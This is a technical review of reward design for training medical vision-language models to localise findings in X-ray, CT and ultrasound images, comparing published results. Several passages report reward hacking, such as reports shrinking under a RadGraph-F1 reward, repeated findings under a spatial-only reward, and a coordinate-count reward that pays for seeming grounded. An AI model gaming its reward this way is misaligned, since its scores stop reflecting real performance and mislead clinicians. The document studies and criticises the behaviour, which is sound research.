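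In the fourth row, the model trained with only MedCLIP and the format reward hardly ever placed a box near the target. Xu and colleagues don't describe the boxes it drew instead, but a model can evidently learn to earn these rewards without finding what the phrase describes. When every box fails the pass mark, only the unreliable MedCLIP score separates them, and that score seems to be useful only when the pass mark can correct it.

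Xu and colleagues also compared their method with BiRD, an earlier medical vision-language model that they retrained on the same base. Their method's Acc@0.5 was 62.18, against 50.12 for BiRD, on ChestX-ray8, where the phrases are disease names. On M3D-RefSeg, a set of slices from 3D scans, it was 74.66, against 70.18 for BiRD. They did not test plain IoU as a reward, so their results can't show whether a reward that gives partial credit for near misses still needs MedCLIP.

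### Raising the pass mark

Yang and colleagues dealt with sparsity by making the pass mark easy at first. Their method, MedLoc-R1, starts with a threshold of 0.3 and raises it towards 0.8 as the model improves. The program keeps statistics on the last 30 training steps and raises the threshold only when all of these conditions hold:

$$\bar{r} \geq P, \qquad \sigma_r \leq S, \qquad \overline{\text{IoU}} - \tau \geq 0.10$$

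Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of recent boxes that passed, $\sigma_r$ is how much that share varied from step to step, and $\overline{\text{IoU}}$ is the mean IoU. $P$ starts at 0.80 and $S$ at 0.20, and both become more lenient at higher thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 0.45, 85 per cent of recent boxes passed, the variation is 0.15 and the mean IoU is 0.58. All the conditions hold, so the threshold rises to 0.60, and a box with an IoU of 0.55 no longer earns a reward. The later thresholds are 0.70 and 0.80.

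Yang and colleagues tested this on skin photographs (HAM10000), side-view foot X-rays (HEEL) and thyroid images (TN3K). Each cell below gives the percentage of boxes that reached an IoU of 0.5, then the percentage that reached 0.8. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.75 / 3.39 | 13.64 / 1.64 | 9.74 / 1.29 |
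| SFT | 90.31 / 74.22 | 92.01 / 45.18 | 62.39 / 28.71 |
| GRPO, fixed pass mark of 0.5 | 64.65 / 18.57 | 66.79 / 4.17 | 43.01 / 10.85 |
| GRPO, plain IoU | 92.86 / 69.25 | 74.24 / 11.49 | 57.17 / 21.88 |
| GRPO, pass mark raised on a timetable | 88.92 / 64.35 | 67.63 / 25.05 | 43.50 / 15.62 |
| GRPO, pass mark raised with performance | 94.46 / 76.02 | 94.19 / 47.35 | 66.18 / 29.60 |

The fixed pass mark performs badly, and worse than plain IoU in every column of the results table. Yang and colleagues show a heel X-ray on which the model trained with the fixed pass mark drew a box more than three times the size of the true one, for an IoU of 0.23. MedLoc-R1's box for the same image had an IoU of 0.84.

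SFT looks much stronger than the paper's emphasis on reinforcement learning suggests. It beats plain IoU on five of the six measures. MedLoc-R1 beats SFT on all six, but by only 2 to 4 points at the 0.5 threshold and 1 to 2 points at 0.8. The standard deviations between runs are mostly similar in size to these gaps, and the significance tests in the results table cover the other GRPO methods but not SFT. Yang and colleagues also evaluated the models at step 1,000, which favours methods that learn quickly, and plain IoU might have caught up with more training.

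Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain IoU to early boxes all scoring about the same, which leaves GRPO too little contrast. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences into full-sized advantages. It seems more likely that plain IoU makes the model respond to trivial differences between poor boxes, just as the MedCLIP score can, whereas a low pass mark gives those boxes the same score and rewards only clearly better ones. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

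The schedule also has to be well tuned. On the skin images, removing any one of the three conditions cut Acc@0.5 to between 82 and 91 per cent, and a more aggressive schedule with fixed settings cut it to 71.54 per cent. Plain IoU, which has no schedule to tune, reached 92.86 per cent.

On the thyroid images, the threshold probably never rose above 0.45, unless the model did much better on the training images than on the test images. At least 80 per cent of recent boxes had to pass at 0.45 before the threshold moved to 0.60, and the finished model reached an IoU of 0.5 on only 66 per cent of the test images. If so, most of its 23-point lead over the fixed threshold came from the easier start, and raising the threshold later contributed little.

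MedLoc-R1's largest gains over plain IoU are on the heel images, where the task was to draw a box around the heel bone. This bone appears in every heel image, including the 1,842 that show no disease, so the gains are improvements in localising normal anatomy rather than abnormalities.

Yang and colleagues also reran MedGround-R1 on their data, which provides the missing comparison with plain IoU. Its Acc@0.5 was 88.23 on skin, 89.52 on the heel and 51.43 on the thyroid. It did better than plain IoU on the heel but worse on skin and the thyroid, and it did worse than SFT on all three. Xu and colleagues had found that SFT did much worse than MedGround-R1. The amount of data may explain the difference. SFT overfitted on the 890 examples in MS-CXR, while Yang and colleagues had between 2,655 and 8,012 training images in each set.

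### More than one box

All of these rewards assume one target and one predicted box. A chest X-ray can show several patches of disease, and a model can draw too many boxes or too few. Gundersen and colleagues designed a reward for this situation when they trained RadVLM, their chest X-ray model.

Their program first calculates the IoU of every predicted box with every true box. It then pairs them off one to one using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall assignment. Each matched pair earns credit in proportion to its IoU, while unmatched boxes on either side lower the score. Gundersen and colleagues call the result a soft F1 score, after the F1 score that combines precision and recall. They describe it in words, and the formula that best fits their description is

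$$\text{soft F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{sum of the matched IoUs}}{\text{number of predicted boxes} + \text{number of true boxes}}$$

A more literal reading would put only the matched IoUs and the unmatched boxes in the denominator. A single predicted box would then score 1 however slightly it overlapped a single true box, which would defeat the purpose of partial credit.

Suppose a radiologist has marked two patches of pneumonia on a film. The model's box for the first patch is the near miss from the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.39. The model also draws an extra box over healthy lung and misses the second patch. The first row of the table gives the scores for this answer, and the other rows change one or more of the errors. The pass mark and plain IoU are applied only to the first patch and its box, as in the single-target experiments.

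| Predicted boxes | Pass mark of 0.5 | Plain IoU | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, surplus box, second patch missed | 0 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Near miss, second patch missed | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Near miss, surplus box, second patch exact | 0 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Near miss, second patch exact | 0 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| First patch exact, surplus box, second patch missed | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both patches exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

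Neither the surplus box nor the missed patch affects the pass mark or plain IoU. The pass mark also gives no credit for the near miss. Averaging the IoU over all the true boxes would penalise the missed patch but not surplus boxes, so the model could cover the film with them.

Soft F1 responds to all three errors but combines them into one number, so it can give the same score to answers that a clinician would probably not regard as equally good. On an image with two patches, a model that finds one exactly, misses the other and invents a third scores 0.50. A model that finds both patches with an IoU of 0.5 each and invents nothing also scores 0.50.

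The formula can also reward guessing. Adding a box raises the expected score if the IoU it is expected to add is more than half the current score, so the threshold is lower on images where the model is doing worse. In the second row the score is 0.26, which puts the threshold at 0.13. A guess with a one-in-five chance of matching the second patch exactly, and no overlap otherwise, has an expected IoU of 0.20. The reward therefore favours drawing the box, although it will be wrong four times out of five.

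### What the soft F1 reward achieved

Gundersen and colleagues measured localisation with mean average precision (mAP), counting a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with an unmatched true box exceeded 0.5. They tested boxes for anatomical regions, for abnormalities, and for phrases from two collections of chest X-rays, MS-CXR and PadChest-GR. RadVLM is a general-purpose model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on more than a million chest X-ray examples.

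| Model | Anatomy | Abnormalities | Phrases, MS-CXR | Phrases, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL with GRPO | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| RadVLM (SFT) | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM with GRPO | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |
| RadVLM with written reasoning and GRPO | 84.9 | 43.9 | 86.4 | 60.5 |

GRPO greatly improved the general-purpose model, but it still scored below SFT on all four tests. Adding GRPO after SFT gave the best results on three of them, with gains over SFT of 1.7 to 4.0 points. The smallest gain was on abnormalities, where the score is still little more than half that for anatomy. Gundersen and colleagues did not compare soft F1 with plain IoU or a pass mark, so the table shows how much GRPO helps with this reward, but not how much the scoring rule contributes. The choice of rule also matters less when training starts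 from a good SFT model, because fewer groups of boxes fail completely.

Written reasoning did not help overall. Gundersen and colleagues trained a model to reason in text before giving its boxes, using about 28,000 explanations for boxes and reports that a larger model had written with access to the correct answers. After GRPO, it scored 0.4 points higher on anatomy than the model without written reasoning, but lower on the other three tests, and it required more computation. They mention as a possible reason that the model reasons only in words, without looking at the image again.

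Gundersen and colleagues also improved RadVLM's written reports with GRPO. But they trained grounding and report writing in separate runs with separate rewards, and used soft F1 only for grounding. The gains in localisation therefore provide no evidence about hallucinated findings in reports.

The report experiments show how much the choice of reward can matter. With RadCliQ as the reward, all seven measures of report quality improved. One of them was GREEN, which uses a language model to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors. It rose from 29.1 to 32.7 although it was not part of the reward. Gundersen and colleagues then tried rewarding RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings and relationships that a trained network extracts from the generated and reference reports. The average report shrank from 207 characters to 93, leaving less room for both hallucinated and real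 findings. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but GREEN fell to 23.5 and CheXbert micro-F1, which checks the reported conditions against a fixed list, fell from 49.0 to 34.1. Gundersen and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

### Overlap without recognition

Dukre and colleagues tested a plain IoU reward on questions about several images, such as finding what changed between two scans or following a structure from one CT slice to the next. Their benchmark, MedSG-Bench, has 9,630 test questions in eight tasks. They first used SFT to teach models to write out their reasoning before giving a box, then applied GRPO with a reward for IoU and correct format.

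In the model with 4 billion parameters (4B), the reasoning stage improved mean IoU by 3.56 points over SFT on boxes alone. The gains were concentrated in tasks that require comparing images, with increases of 14.7 and 16.1 points for finding changes between scans. But reasoning lowered the score by 3.2 points for finding a region from a written description, the task closest to RadVLM's, so the disagreement with Gundersen and colleagues is smaller than it first appears.

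GRPO then added very little overall. The table shows the change in mean IoU, in percentage points, for the 4B model and a larger model with 9 billion parameters (9B).

| Task | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a change between aligned scans | +0.96 | +0.16 |
| Finding a change between unaligned scans | +1.91 | +0.10 |
| Matching a structure across views | +0.79 | +1.11 |
| Following a structure across slices | +3.13 | +0.19 |
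| Recognising a concept in a different image | −4.55 | +0.17 |
| Locating an image patch | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| Matching a structure across types of scan | +0.20 | +0.67 |
| Finding a described region | +1.05 | −0.24 |
| All questions | +0.37 | +0.30 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4B model's overall gain runs from 0.05 to 0.69, but it reflects only the choice of test questions. In separate experiments with three training runs, GRPO changed mean IoU by an average of 0.06 points on a development set. Dukre and colleagues also found an error in their early tests that was at least as large as many of the gains in this field. GRPO seemed to lower performance by 3 to 5 points because the exported model had been saved with a lower limit on image resolution. The drop disappeared when they restored the original setting.

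The 4B model did worse on one task, concept grounding. In one example, the model receives a cropped picture of a lung nodule and has to find the same nodule in a full CT slice. Dukre and colleagues suggest that the reward may have improved box placement in other tasks while weakening the model's ability to identify the right target in this one.

The IoU calculation uses only coordinates, so a model can earn a reward without recognising anything. Suppose two similar nodules lie side by side, each filling a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the model can't tell which one it is looking for. If it picks one at random and draws a perfect box, its IoU is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it draws one box around both, the overlap is 10,000 pixels out of 20,000, and the IoU is 0.5 every time. Both strategies therefore earn the same average reward under plain IoU. With a pass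 mark of 0.5, the box around both earns the reward every time, but the random choice earns it only half the time.

This doesn't fully explain the 4B result, because the model also lost overlap in concept grounding. Its Acc@0.5 on that task fell by 6.70 points and its mean IoU fell by 4.55. If the boxes that newly failed account for the whole loss, each lost about 0.68 of IoU on average, which is more consistent with boxes moving to the wrong structure than with boxes growing to cover two structures. The loss of recognition did not increase the model's reward on these questions. It is more likely that training on all eight tasks together made the model worse at concept grounding while improving it on other tasks.

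Dukre and colleagues did not isolate the cause and offer their explanation as a hypothesis. The 9B model received the same kind of reward without a measurable loss in concept grounding, so rewarding overlap does not inevitably damage grounding. They recommend testing rewards that give credit for identifying the target correctly as well as for covering it.

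## What happens when the reward joins the box to the written finding?

A reward for boxes alone does not score the diagnosis, so designers who want to improve both have to combine a localisation score with a score for the text. The simplest way is to add them, as Zhou and colleagues did for UMed-LVLM. In an additive reward, each part adds to the total independently, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A gated reward counts one part only if another has met some standard. In gated rewards for medical imaging, the finding usually counts only if its box is good enough.

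Let $B$ be the IoU of the predicted box, $F$ a score from 0 to 1 for the written finding, and $\tau$ the IoU that opens the gate. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{additive}} = B + F, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} B + F & \text{if } B > \tau \\ B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a chest film shows fluid at the base of the right lung, and a model samples four answers. Each answer names either "pleural effusion" (correct) or "pneumonia" (wrong), and places its box at the base of either the right lung (correct) or the left lung (wrong). The table gives the reward for each answer with $\tau = 0.25$, and the advantage GRPO would calculate from it.

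| Answer | $B$ | $F$ | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right finding, right region | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | +1.41 | 1.8 | +1.55 |
| Right finding, wrong region | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.16 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Wrong finding, right region | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.8 | +0.20 |
| Wrong finding, wrong region | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.88 |

Under the additive reward, training makes "pleural effusion" with a box on the healthy side slightly more likely. The gate corrects this by giving that answer no reward, but this also lowers the group's average reward. "Pneumonia" with a well-placed box still gets 0.8 for its box, which is now above the average, so training makes this hallucinated finding slightly more likely.

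The signs depend on which answers are in the group. If every box passes the gate, the two rewards are identical. In general, a gate on the box guards against correct findings with misplaced boxes, but it does nothing directly about a wrong finding when the box is in the right place.

### A report built region by region

In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) used a gated reward to train a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, as Gundersen and colleagues did, and trained it in three stages.

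The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 120,000 pairs of images and reports from MIMIC-CXR, which taught the model to write a report directly. The second stage fine-tuned it on 13,000 examples in which a reasoning trace comes before the report. The trace lists anatomical regions, each with its name, a box and a short description of what the region shows. The boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, which covers 38 regions. The third stage was GRPO on 74,000 examples, with eight sampled responses for each. This stage took 35 hours on eight GPUs, while the first two together took four and a half hours.

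During GRPO, a program checks each response in a fixed order. A response gets no reward if its layout is wrong or if any region it lists has no box. Musinguzi and colleagues made correct layout a precondition because it is easy to get right, and it outweighed the other scores when it was added to them as a separate term.

The program then matches the predicted regions to the annotated ones by name and calculates the IoU of each pair. The spatial reward is the mean IoU over all the annotated regions, and a region that the response leaves out counts as 0. The factual reward is the RadGraph-F1 score of the model's description of a region against the reference description of the same region. The total is

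$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25] \times R_{\text{factual}}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Musinguzi and colleagues explain that regions below the threshold contribute only their spatial score, so the gate seems to work region by region, although the formula doesn't show how the regional scores add up.

A threshold of 0.25 is lenient. A box of the right size passes even if it is almost 60 per cent of its own width too far to one side, and so does a correctly centred box with almost four times the true area.

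### Better reports, by the measure that training rewarded

The table gives the scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set after each stage. BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR measure how closely the wording matches the radiologist's report, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare the two texts more loosely.

| Stage | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.0 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 52.0 | 16.9 |
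| SFT with reasoning traces | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.1 | 54.2 | 20.4 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 28.5 | 32.5 | 56.3 | 27.9 |

GRPO improved every score. BLEU-2 rose by more than half and RadGraph-F1 by more than a third. The finished model also had the highest RadGraph-F1 of the models compared, ahead of UniRG-CXR (26.7) and RadVLM-GRPO (25.7), which also learned to write reports by reinforcement learning. Those two did better on some of the wording measures. Their trained weights are not public, so Musinguzi and colleagues rebuilt both from the published descriptions, and the originals might score differently.

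The advantage carried over to IU X-ray, a dataset not used in training. The model's RadGraph-F1 there was 36.5, compared with about 36 for UniRG-CXR and 24.7 for RadVLM-GRPO.

RadGraph-F1 is a poor measure of this model's performance, however, because it was also part of the reward. When Gundersen and colleagues rewarded it directly, the generated reports became shorter and other clinical scores fell. Musinguzi and colleagues applied it to regional descriptions, which may be harder to game by shortening the text, but they report no clinical measure independent of training.

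None of the five measures counts hallucinated findings. RadGraph-F1 falls when a report contains facts the reference lacks, but it rises when a report leaves less out, so the score can improve even as unmatched facts increase. Suppose a reference report contains 10 facts. A draft with 10 facts, of which 4 match, has an F1 of 0.40 and 6 unmatched facts. A longer draft with 15 facts, of which 6 match, has an F1 of 0.48 and 9 unmatched facts. This may apply here, since the reasoning stage had shortened the reports, and the recovery in BLEU-2, which penalises short texts, suggests that GRPO lengthened them again.

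Musinguzi and colleagues say that checking the reasoning reduced both omissions and hallucinated findings, but they base this on reading a selection of reports and give no numbers.

### Each reward on its own

To separate the effects of the two rewards, Musinguzi and colleagues repeated the GRPO stage with a quarter of the data and tested the results on the validation set. They also varied the gate.

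| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.36 | 24.74 | 28.85 | 55.22 | 21.18 |
| Spatial only | 6.63 | 25.27 | 28.46 | 52.30 | 20.68 |
| Factual only | 4.69 | 25.17 | 26.87 | 54.27 | 20.27 |
| Both, gate at 0.25 | 7.89 | 27.12 | 32.25 | 55.25 | 23.73 |
| Both, gate at 0 | 4.69 | 25.17 | 26.87 | 54.27 | 20.27 |
| Both, gate at 0.5 | 4.98 | 24.78 | 27.62 | 54.74 | 20.21 |

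With the spatial reward alone, the model put its boxes in the right places but wrote identical findings for different regions. Musinguzi and colleagues call this reward hacking, but that may not be the best term, since repeating a sentence doesn't raise the spatial score. The text could deteriorate because the reward didn't depend on it.

They report the opposite fault in the model trained with the factual reward alone, which attached correct findings to the wrong regions. The program matches regions by name, so presumably the name and description were right but the box was in the wrong place. This model scored lower than the one trained with neither reward on every measure except ROUGE-L.

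The evidence for this second form of reward hacking is weaker. Musinguzi and colleagues point out that the factual reward alone would allow it, and they take the low scores as support, but they don't publish the IoU of that model's boxes. It is also unclear why misplaced boxes in the trace would make the report worse. Musinguzi and colleagues suggest that the reward reinforced false associations between regions and text, which is possible but untested.

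They also conclude that the spatial reward matters most, because a model trained on it alone came close to the full version. The RadGraph-F1 scores don't support this, as that model scored three points below the full version and half a point below the model with neither reward component. The half-point difference may be noise, since the paper gives no measure of variation for the ablation results. The paper also doesn't make clear what GRPO was optimising in the model with neither component, or whether that model had any reinforcement learning at all.

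The table gives the same five scores, to two decimal places, for the gate at 0 and for the factual reward alone. These scores should differ, because with the gate at 0 the model should still earn the spatial reward, plus the factual reward whenever its box touches the true one, which is almost exactly an additive reward. One experiment has probably been entered twice. If the figures belong to the factual-only model, the paper contains no test of a gated reward against an additive one, although the gate is the first contribution it lists.

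The low scores with a gate of 0.5 are easier to understand. Musinguzi and colleagues attribute them to too few responses earning the factual reward early in training. When few regions pass the gate, the total reward is little more than the spatial reward, and the result (20.21) is indeed close to that of the spatial reward alone (20.68).

Another experiment compares a reward for the trace, a reward for the final report, and both together. RadGraph-F1 was 23.2 with the trace reward, 21.0 with the report reward and 27.9 with both. The model trained only on its trace tended to list findings one by one, with separate sentences for fluid on the left and fluid on the right, where a radiologist would write "bilateral". Adding the report reward raised the score by 4.7 points, a large contribution to the headline result. Yet the published formula has no term for the final report, and the paper doesn't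 specify how the report reward was calculated or weighted.

### What the boxes anchor

The experiments by Musinguzi and colleagues support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the method ensures "every diagnostic claim in the final report is anchored in localized visual evidence".

The boxes mark named parts of the anatomy, not lesions, so the correct box for the left lung is the same whether the lung is healthy or has fluid at the base. A model that wrongly reports an effusion there can still draw a perfect box and receive the full spatial reward. Only the comparison with the reference text can lower its total. A model could also pass a gate of 0.25 on many regions using general knowledge of chests, and the gate would then soon stop making any difference.

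The spatial score also covers only the annotated regions. If the annotation describes the heart and the right lung, a response could get both exactly right and then add a third entry falsely reporting a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. The mean IoU would still be 1, and the factual scores for the heart and the right lung wouldn't change. Because omitting an annotated region lowers the reward but adding an extra one doesn't, the reward encourages the model to list more regions and report a finding for each. A reward for the final report could penalise the false pneumothorax if the model repeated it there, depending on how that reward works.

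The reward formula does not compare the trace with the report, so a report can contain a finding that no region in the trace supports. Musinguzi and colleagues give an example where the report mentions "bilateral pleural effusions", a phrase that appears in no single entry of the trace but follows from two of them. They take this as a sign that the model reasons from its regional observations. The phrase is a reasonable summary of the two entries, but a model trained on 120,000 radiology reports might have written it anyway. A more convincing test would be to change an entry in the trace and check whether the report changes too.

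The method does provide a list of separate statements, each tied to a named region, that a radiologist can check one at a time. This helps in auditing a report even if the model didn't reach its conclusions that way. Musinguzi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model may have learned to satisfy the reward rather than to understand the image.

### Boxes around the abnormality

Other groups have combined a diagnosis score with boxes that mark the lesion itself, which are harder for a model to get right from general knowledge.

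Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, trained a model on 2.61 million examples from nine clinical domains, including X-rays, CT, skin photographs and electrocardiograms. Their reward is additive:

$$R = 0.6 \times \text{F1 of the diagnosis} + 0.2 \times \text{IoU} + 0.2 \times \text{auxiliary score}$$

The auxiliary score covers layout and the thoroughness of the reasoning. In the example of the lung with fluid, the right finding on the wrong region earns 0.6, and the wrong finding on the right region earns 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The diagnosis therefore affects the reward much more than the box does, and a model can score well while marking the wrong place.

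The IoU is unusual in two ways. First, the program compares each box with a segmentation mask, which traces the outline of the abnormality pixel by pixel. Since most lesions aren't rectangular, even a good box scores below 1. The tightest square around a circular lesion scores 0.79. Second, the program keeps only the best box, so a model could scatter boxes across an image and be rewarded for the one that fit best. The soft F1 reward that Gundersen and colleagues designed would penalise the extra boxes.

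Dai and colleagues report that their model's IoU was about ten times that of the open models they compared it with, and similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Its average F1 for image diagnosis was 0.286, against 0.200 with ordinary GRPO. That gain comes from a change to the training algorithm that gives more weight to rare and difficult types of data, so it doesn't show what the IoU term contributed. Clinicians also graded how relevant the model's reasoning was to the diagnosis, and found most of it highly relevant. But the final answer can fail to reflect relevant reasoning. On one chest X-ray, the model identified a pacemaker and then answered "No finding". The main results are accuracy, F1 and IoU, and don't include a count of hallucinated findings.

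Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a gated reward for lesions in *Echo-α*, their work on ultrasound. Echo-α is a vision-language model that can call a separate detector, a network trained only to find lesions in one organ. It processes the image, gets candidate boxes from the detector, and then outputs a location and a category. For the kidney, the categories are diseases such as cysts, stones and malignant tumours. For the breast, they are grades on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a lesion looks.

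The model receives the category reward only when its box is good enough. Zhang and colleagues add two rewards for the box itself, one based on IoU and one on distance-IoU, which subtracts a penalty for the distance between the centres of the predicted and reference boxes. This distance penalty lets GRPO rank even boxes that miss the lesion completely. A small penalty for each call to the detector discourages unnecessary calls. The paper doesn't give the threshold for a good enough box or the weights used in the reward.

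As in the chest example, a well-placed box still earns its rewards when the category is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found it difficult to optimise localisation and diagnosis equally well together. They first trained a model with more weight on the boxes, then trained it further with more weight on the diagnosis, and they report the two versions as separate models. A clinician who takes the diagnosis from one and the box from the other has no assurance that they match.

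The version trained for localisation did slightly better than the detector it uses. When a match required an IoU of at least 0.5 and the correct category, its F1 was 56.7 on kidney images from a hospital outside the training data, against 52.6 for the detector. On breast images from an outside hospital, the figures were 43.8 and 42.0. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the detector was ahead on both sets of breast images, so the reward seems to have helped the model choose among lesions more than it made the boxes more precise. The version trained for diagnosis was right on 74.9 per cent of the outside kidney images and 49.2 per cent of the breast images.

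These tests include images without lesions, and a model that reports a lesion in one of them loses accuracy. Echo-α therefore comes closer to measuring hallucinated findings than the chest X-ray studies do. But the overall accuracy counts false lesions, missed lesions and wrong categories together, and Zhang and colleagues don't report these errors separately. They also don't compare the gate with an additive reward.

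### Paying for coordinates

The reward for DeepMedix-R1 gives credit for locations without checking whether they are right. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation with Grounded Reasoning*, trained this model to write out its reasoning about a chest X-ray with coordinates for the areas it mentions. The reward program has no annotated box to compare the coordinates with. It counts them, multiplies the count by 0.05, and subtracts 0.2 if any of them lies outside the image.

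The formula then takes the larger of this number and 0.15. "Larger" is probably a misprint for "smaller", which would cap the reward at three coordinates. As printed, every response earns at least 0.15, and each coordinate after the third adds another 0.05 without limit. A response with 27 coordinates would earn 1.35 for them, as much as it would for a perfect answer.

Even with a cap, a model that names the right finding earns the full reward whether it boxes the diseased lung or the healthy one. The reward encourages the model to appear grounded, and whether it actually grounds its findings in the image depends on what it learned earlier.

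Lin and colleagues mainly scored the reports on similarity to the reference and agreement on lists of conditions, and GRPO improved most of these scores. They also had four chest X-ray physicians, in two groups, review the model's reasoning on 210 samples and judge whether each step truly reflected the image. This kind of review is rarer and comes close to counting hallucinated statements, though in the reasoning rather than the final report.

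| Physicians' judgement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to reason | DeepMedix-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that were correct | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| Reasoning that was complete | 0.773 | 0.859 |
| Preferred for its description of image areas | 0.229 | 0.771 |
| Preferred overall | 0.258 | 0.742 |

About a quarter of the reasoning steps were wrong in each model, even though DeepMedix-R1 had trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-ray examples and the other model is a general-purpose one. The two groups of physicians disagreed about which model's steps were more often correct, but both strongly preferred DeepMedix-R1's reasoning, including its descriptions of particular areas. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinate reward, because DeepMedix-R1 also differs in its earlier training. But it suggests that detailed, localised reasoning can be more convincing without being more accurate.

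### Checking the reasoning without boxes

A reward can also compare the places and findings that a model names in words. Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, did this for questions about chest X-rays. Two trained networks turn the model's reasoning into a small knowledge graph, made of entities such as "effusion" and "right base" and of relations that link them, such as "effusion, located at, right base". The program does the same for a reference explanation and measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The total is

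$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5 \times R_{\text{entities}} + 0.5 \times R_{\text{relations}}$$

Suppose the reference describes a small effusion at the right base, and the model answers the question correctly but places the effusion at the left base. The two descriptions share two of four distinct entities, "small" and "effusion", which gives 0.5. They share one of three distinct relations, that "small" describes "effusion", which gives 0.33. The average of these scores is 0.42, and the correct answer adds 1, for a total of 1.42 out of a possible 2. The model therefore loses some reward for an error in its text that a reward for coordinates alone would not penalise. But because the reward is additive, the correct answer still earns full credit.

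Liang and colleagues examined what happens when only the answer counts by having GPT-4o compare the model's reasoning with the reference explanation and classify it as correct, partly wrong or wrong.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer, correct reasoning | Right answer, partly wrong reasoning | Right answer, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.752 | 0.440 | 0.235 | 0.077 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 0.805 | 0.415 | 0.280 | 0.110 |
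| GRPO, entities and relations only | 0.778 | 0.470 | 0.222 | 0.087 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 0.828 | 0.487 | 0.257 | 0.085 |

Rewarding the answer alone produced more right answers but less correct reasoning, while the full reward increased both. As a share of right answers, though, correct reasoning was 59 per cent both before GRPO and after GRPO with the full reward. The extra rewards prevented the decline in this share that rewarding the answer alone would have caused, but did not raise it.

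Some of the differences between versions may also be due to chance. When Liang and colleagues replaced the Jaccard index with F1, the share of right answers fell from 0.828 to 0.802, and the share with correct reasoning fell from 0.487 to 0.450. For any one pair of sets, the Jaccard index equals F1 divided by (2 − F1), so both measures rank overlaps in the same order. Such a small change in the reward should not matter much, so the gap suggests that training runs vary by a few points anyway.

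More fundamentally, the check only compares one text with another. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations from the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, then judged the model's reasoning against them. Liang and colleagues don't count hallucinated findings. The nearest measure is precision, the share of the model's entities and relations that also appear in the reference. It was 0.514 after SFT and 0.522 with the full reward. The reward therefore barely reduced the share of unmatched items, though some of these may be true and missing from the reference.

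*Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary* (Bai, Zeng and Zhu, 2026) replaces the knowledge graph with a judge, a fixed language model that scores the reasoning on criteria such as anatomical localisation and consistency with the evidence. These scores are added to the reward for the right answer. This method has a gate too, but it depends on uncertainty rather than location. The less certain the model is of its words, the more criteria apply and the more they count. The reasoning of a model that is confidently wrong about a scan would therefore get the least scrutiny. Bai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 61.2 per cent on six sets of medical questions, but this figure does not distinguish right answers with invented support from those that rest on the image.

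## Does better localisation lead to fewer hallucinated findings?

The case for localisation rewards assumes that the reward makes a model's boxes more accurate, that a model that finds the right area gives better answers, and that a model that gives better answers reports fewer findings that the image does not show. The first assumption has fair support. Gundersen et al. and Yang et al. both measured more accurate boxes after training with such rewards, though the gains over good supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were small. Experiments on the second have had conflicting results, and few researchers have measured the third.

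### Three outcomes that can move apart

Studies of these models report three kinds of result. Answer accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Similarity to a reference report is how closely a generated report matches a radiologist's, in wording or content. The rate of hallucinated findings is how often the model reports something the image does not show. Only this rate can show whether rewarding localisation reduces hallucinated findings, as hoped.

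Accuracy can improve while hallucinated findings increase. Suppose a model answers the question "Does this film show pneumonia?" for 100 films, half of which do. Training then makes the model more likely to say yes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when pneumonia is present | 30 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| "Yes" when pneumonia is absent | 10 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |

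The model detects 12 more cases and its accuracy rises by 8 points, but it also reports pneumonia on 14 clear films, up from 10. Similarity to a reference report can also rise while false findings increase, as the RadGraph-F1 example in the previous section showed.

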